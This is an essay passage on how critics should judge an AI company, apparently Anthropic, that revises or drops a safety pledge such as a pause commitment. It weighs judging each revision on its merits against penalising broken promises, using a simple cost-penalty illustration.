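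A promise becoming more expensive to keep is usually a poor reason to break it. People want promises partly because the other side may later be tempted to do something else. A pledge that lapses as soon as it becomes expensive gives little assurance about the situation people were worried about.

Anthropic's better argument was that if it paused alone, no one would be safer. If that is correct, the people the pledge was meant to protect would gain nothing from holding the company to it, just as Ben would have no use for a lift to an airport that had closed. But Anthropic judged the evidence itself and benefited from the conclusion it reached. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a company should mention foreseeable obstacles when it makes a promise. Anthropic's original exception covered only an extreme emergency.

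Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes something to the person they made it to. If Ann misses the trip because she stopped to help at an accident, she should call Ben, explain, and perhaps pay for his taxi. Similarly, a company that breaks a pledge for a good reason owes people a clear account of which promise it dropped and why, and it should look for another way to provide the protection it promised.

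### Two ways to judge a revision

Karnofsky wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, while Habryka thinks a company should answer for breaking a promise even when the change is right.

Critics who followed the first approach would ask whether the old rule or the new one reduces risk more, given what people have learnt since. They would praise an improvement even if it loosened a commitment, and oppose a harmful change even if the company had reserved the right to make it. This makes it easier for companies to correct mistakes and keeps attention on safety.

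A company nearly always knows more about its models than its critics do, so it will usually have a plausible argument for revising a pledge. If critics forgive every revision that sounds reasonable, they can learn from a pledge only that the company will do whatever seems reasonable at the time, which it could have said without making a pledge.

Critics who took the second approach would record the broken promise and give less weight to the company's next one. They might also ask what the company will do for people who relied on the promise. They wouldn't have to demand that the company restore the old rule.

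Penalizing every revision can also discourage companies from revising pledges for bad reasons while still letting them revise for good ones, and critics don't have to judge the reasons. Suppose a company gains 3 units from revising a pledge that is merely inconvenient and 10 from revising one that is a mistake. Without a penalty, it will revise the pledge in both cases, but with a penalty of 5, it will revise only the mistaken one.

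A penalty for withdrawing pledges can deter companies from dropping inconvenient pledges and still let them correct mistaken ones only if the mistaken ones cost more to keep. A pause commitment might be merely inconvenient and still cost a company 20 units, so a penalty of 5 would not stop the company from withdrawing it. A penalty above 20 would, but it would also stop the company from correcting mistakes that cost 10.

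The second approach is more convincing for pledges that a company presented as firm and benefited from. A company that let its staff describe a pledge as binding should lose more trust for revising it than one that stated the conditions prominently. Early notice and honest reasons should reduce that loss, because otherwise companies have little reason to withdraw a pledge openly rather than quietly.

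The merits of the new policy still matter, but they should be judged separately from the promise. A dangerous policy would be just as dangerous if the company had never promised anything better. If the new policy is an improvement, the company can deserve credit for it and still lose some trust over the promise. Critics who combine the two judgements may defend a bad policy because a company once promised to follow it, or excuse a misleading promise because they like what replaced it.

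Hallsworth worries that fear of being called a hypocrite keeps people silent about important issues, and penalising companies for revising their pledges could silence them too. The risk should be smaller if critics mainly penalise companies for making a pledge sound firmer than it was, because a company can avoid that by stating its conditions from the start. But if audiences think less of people who qualify their principles, a conditional pledge may earn less trust than an absolute one. Critics who want companies to be open about their conditions would then have to give them some credit for doing so, instead of treating every condition as an evasion.
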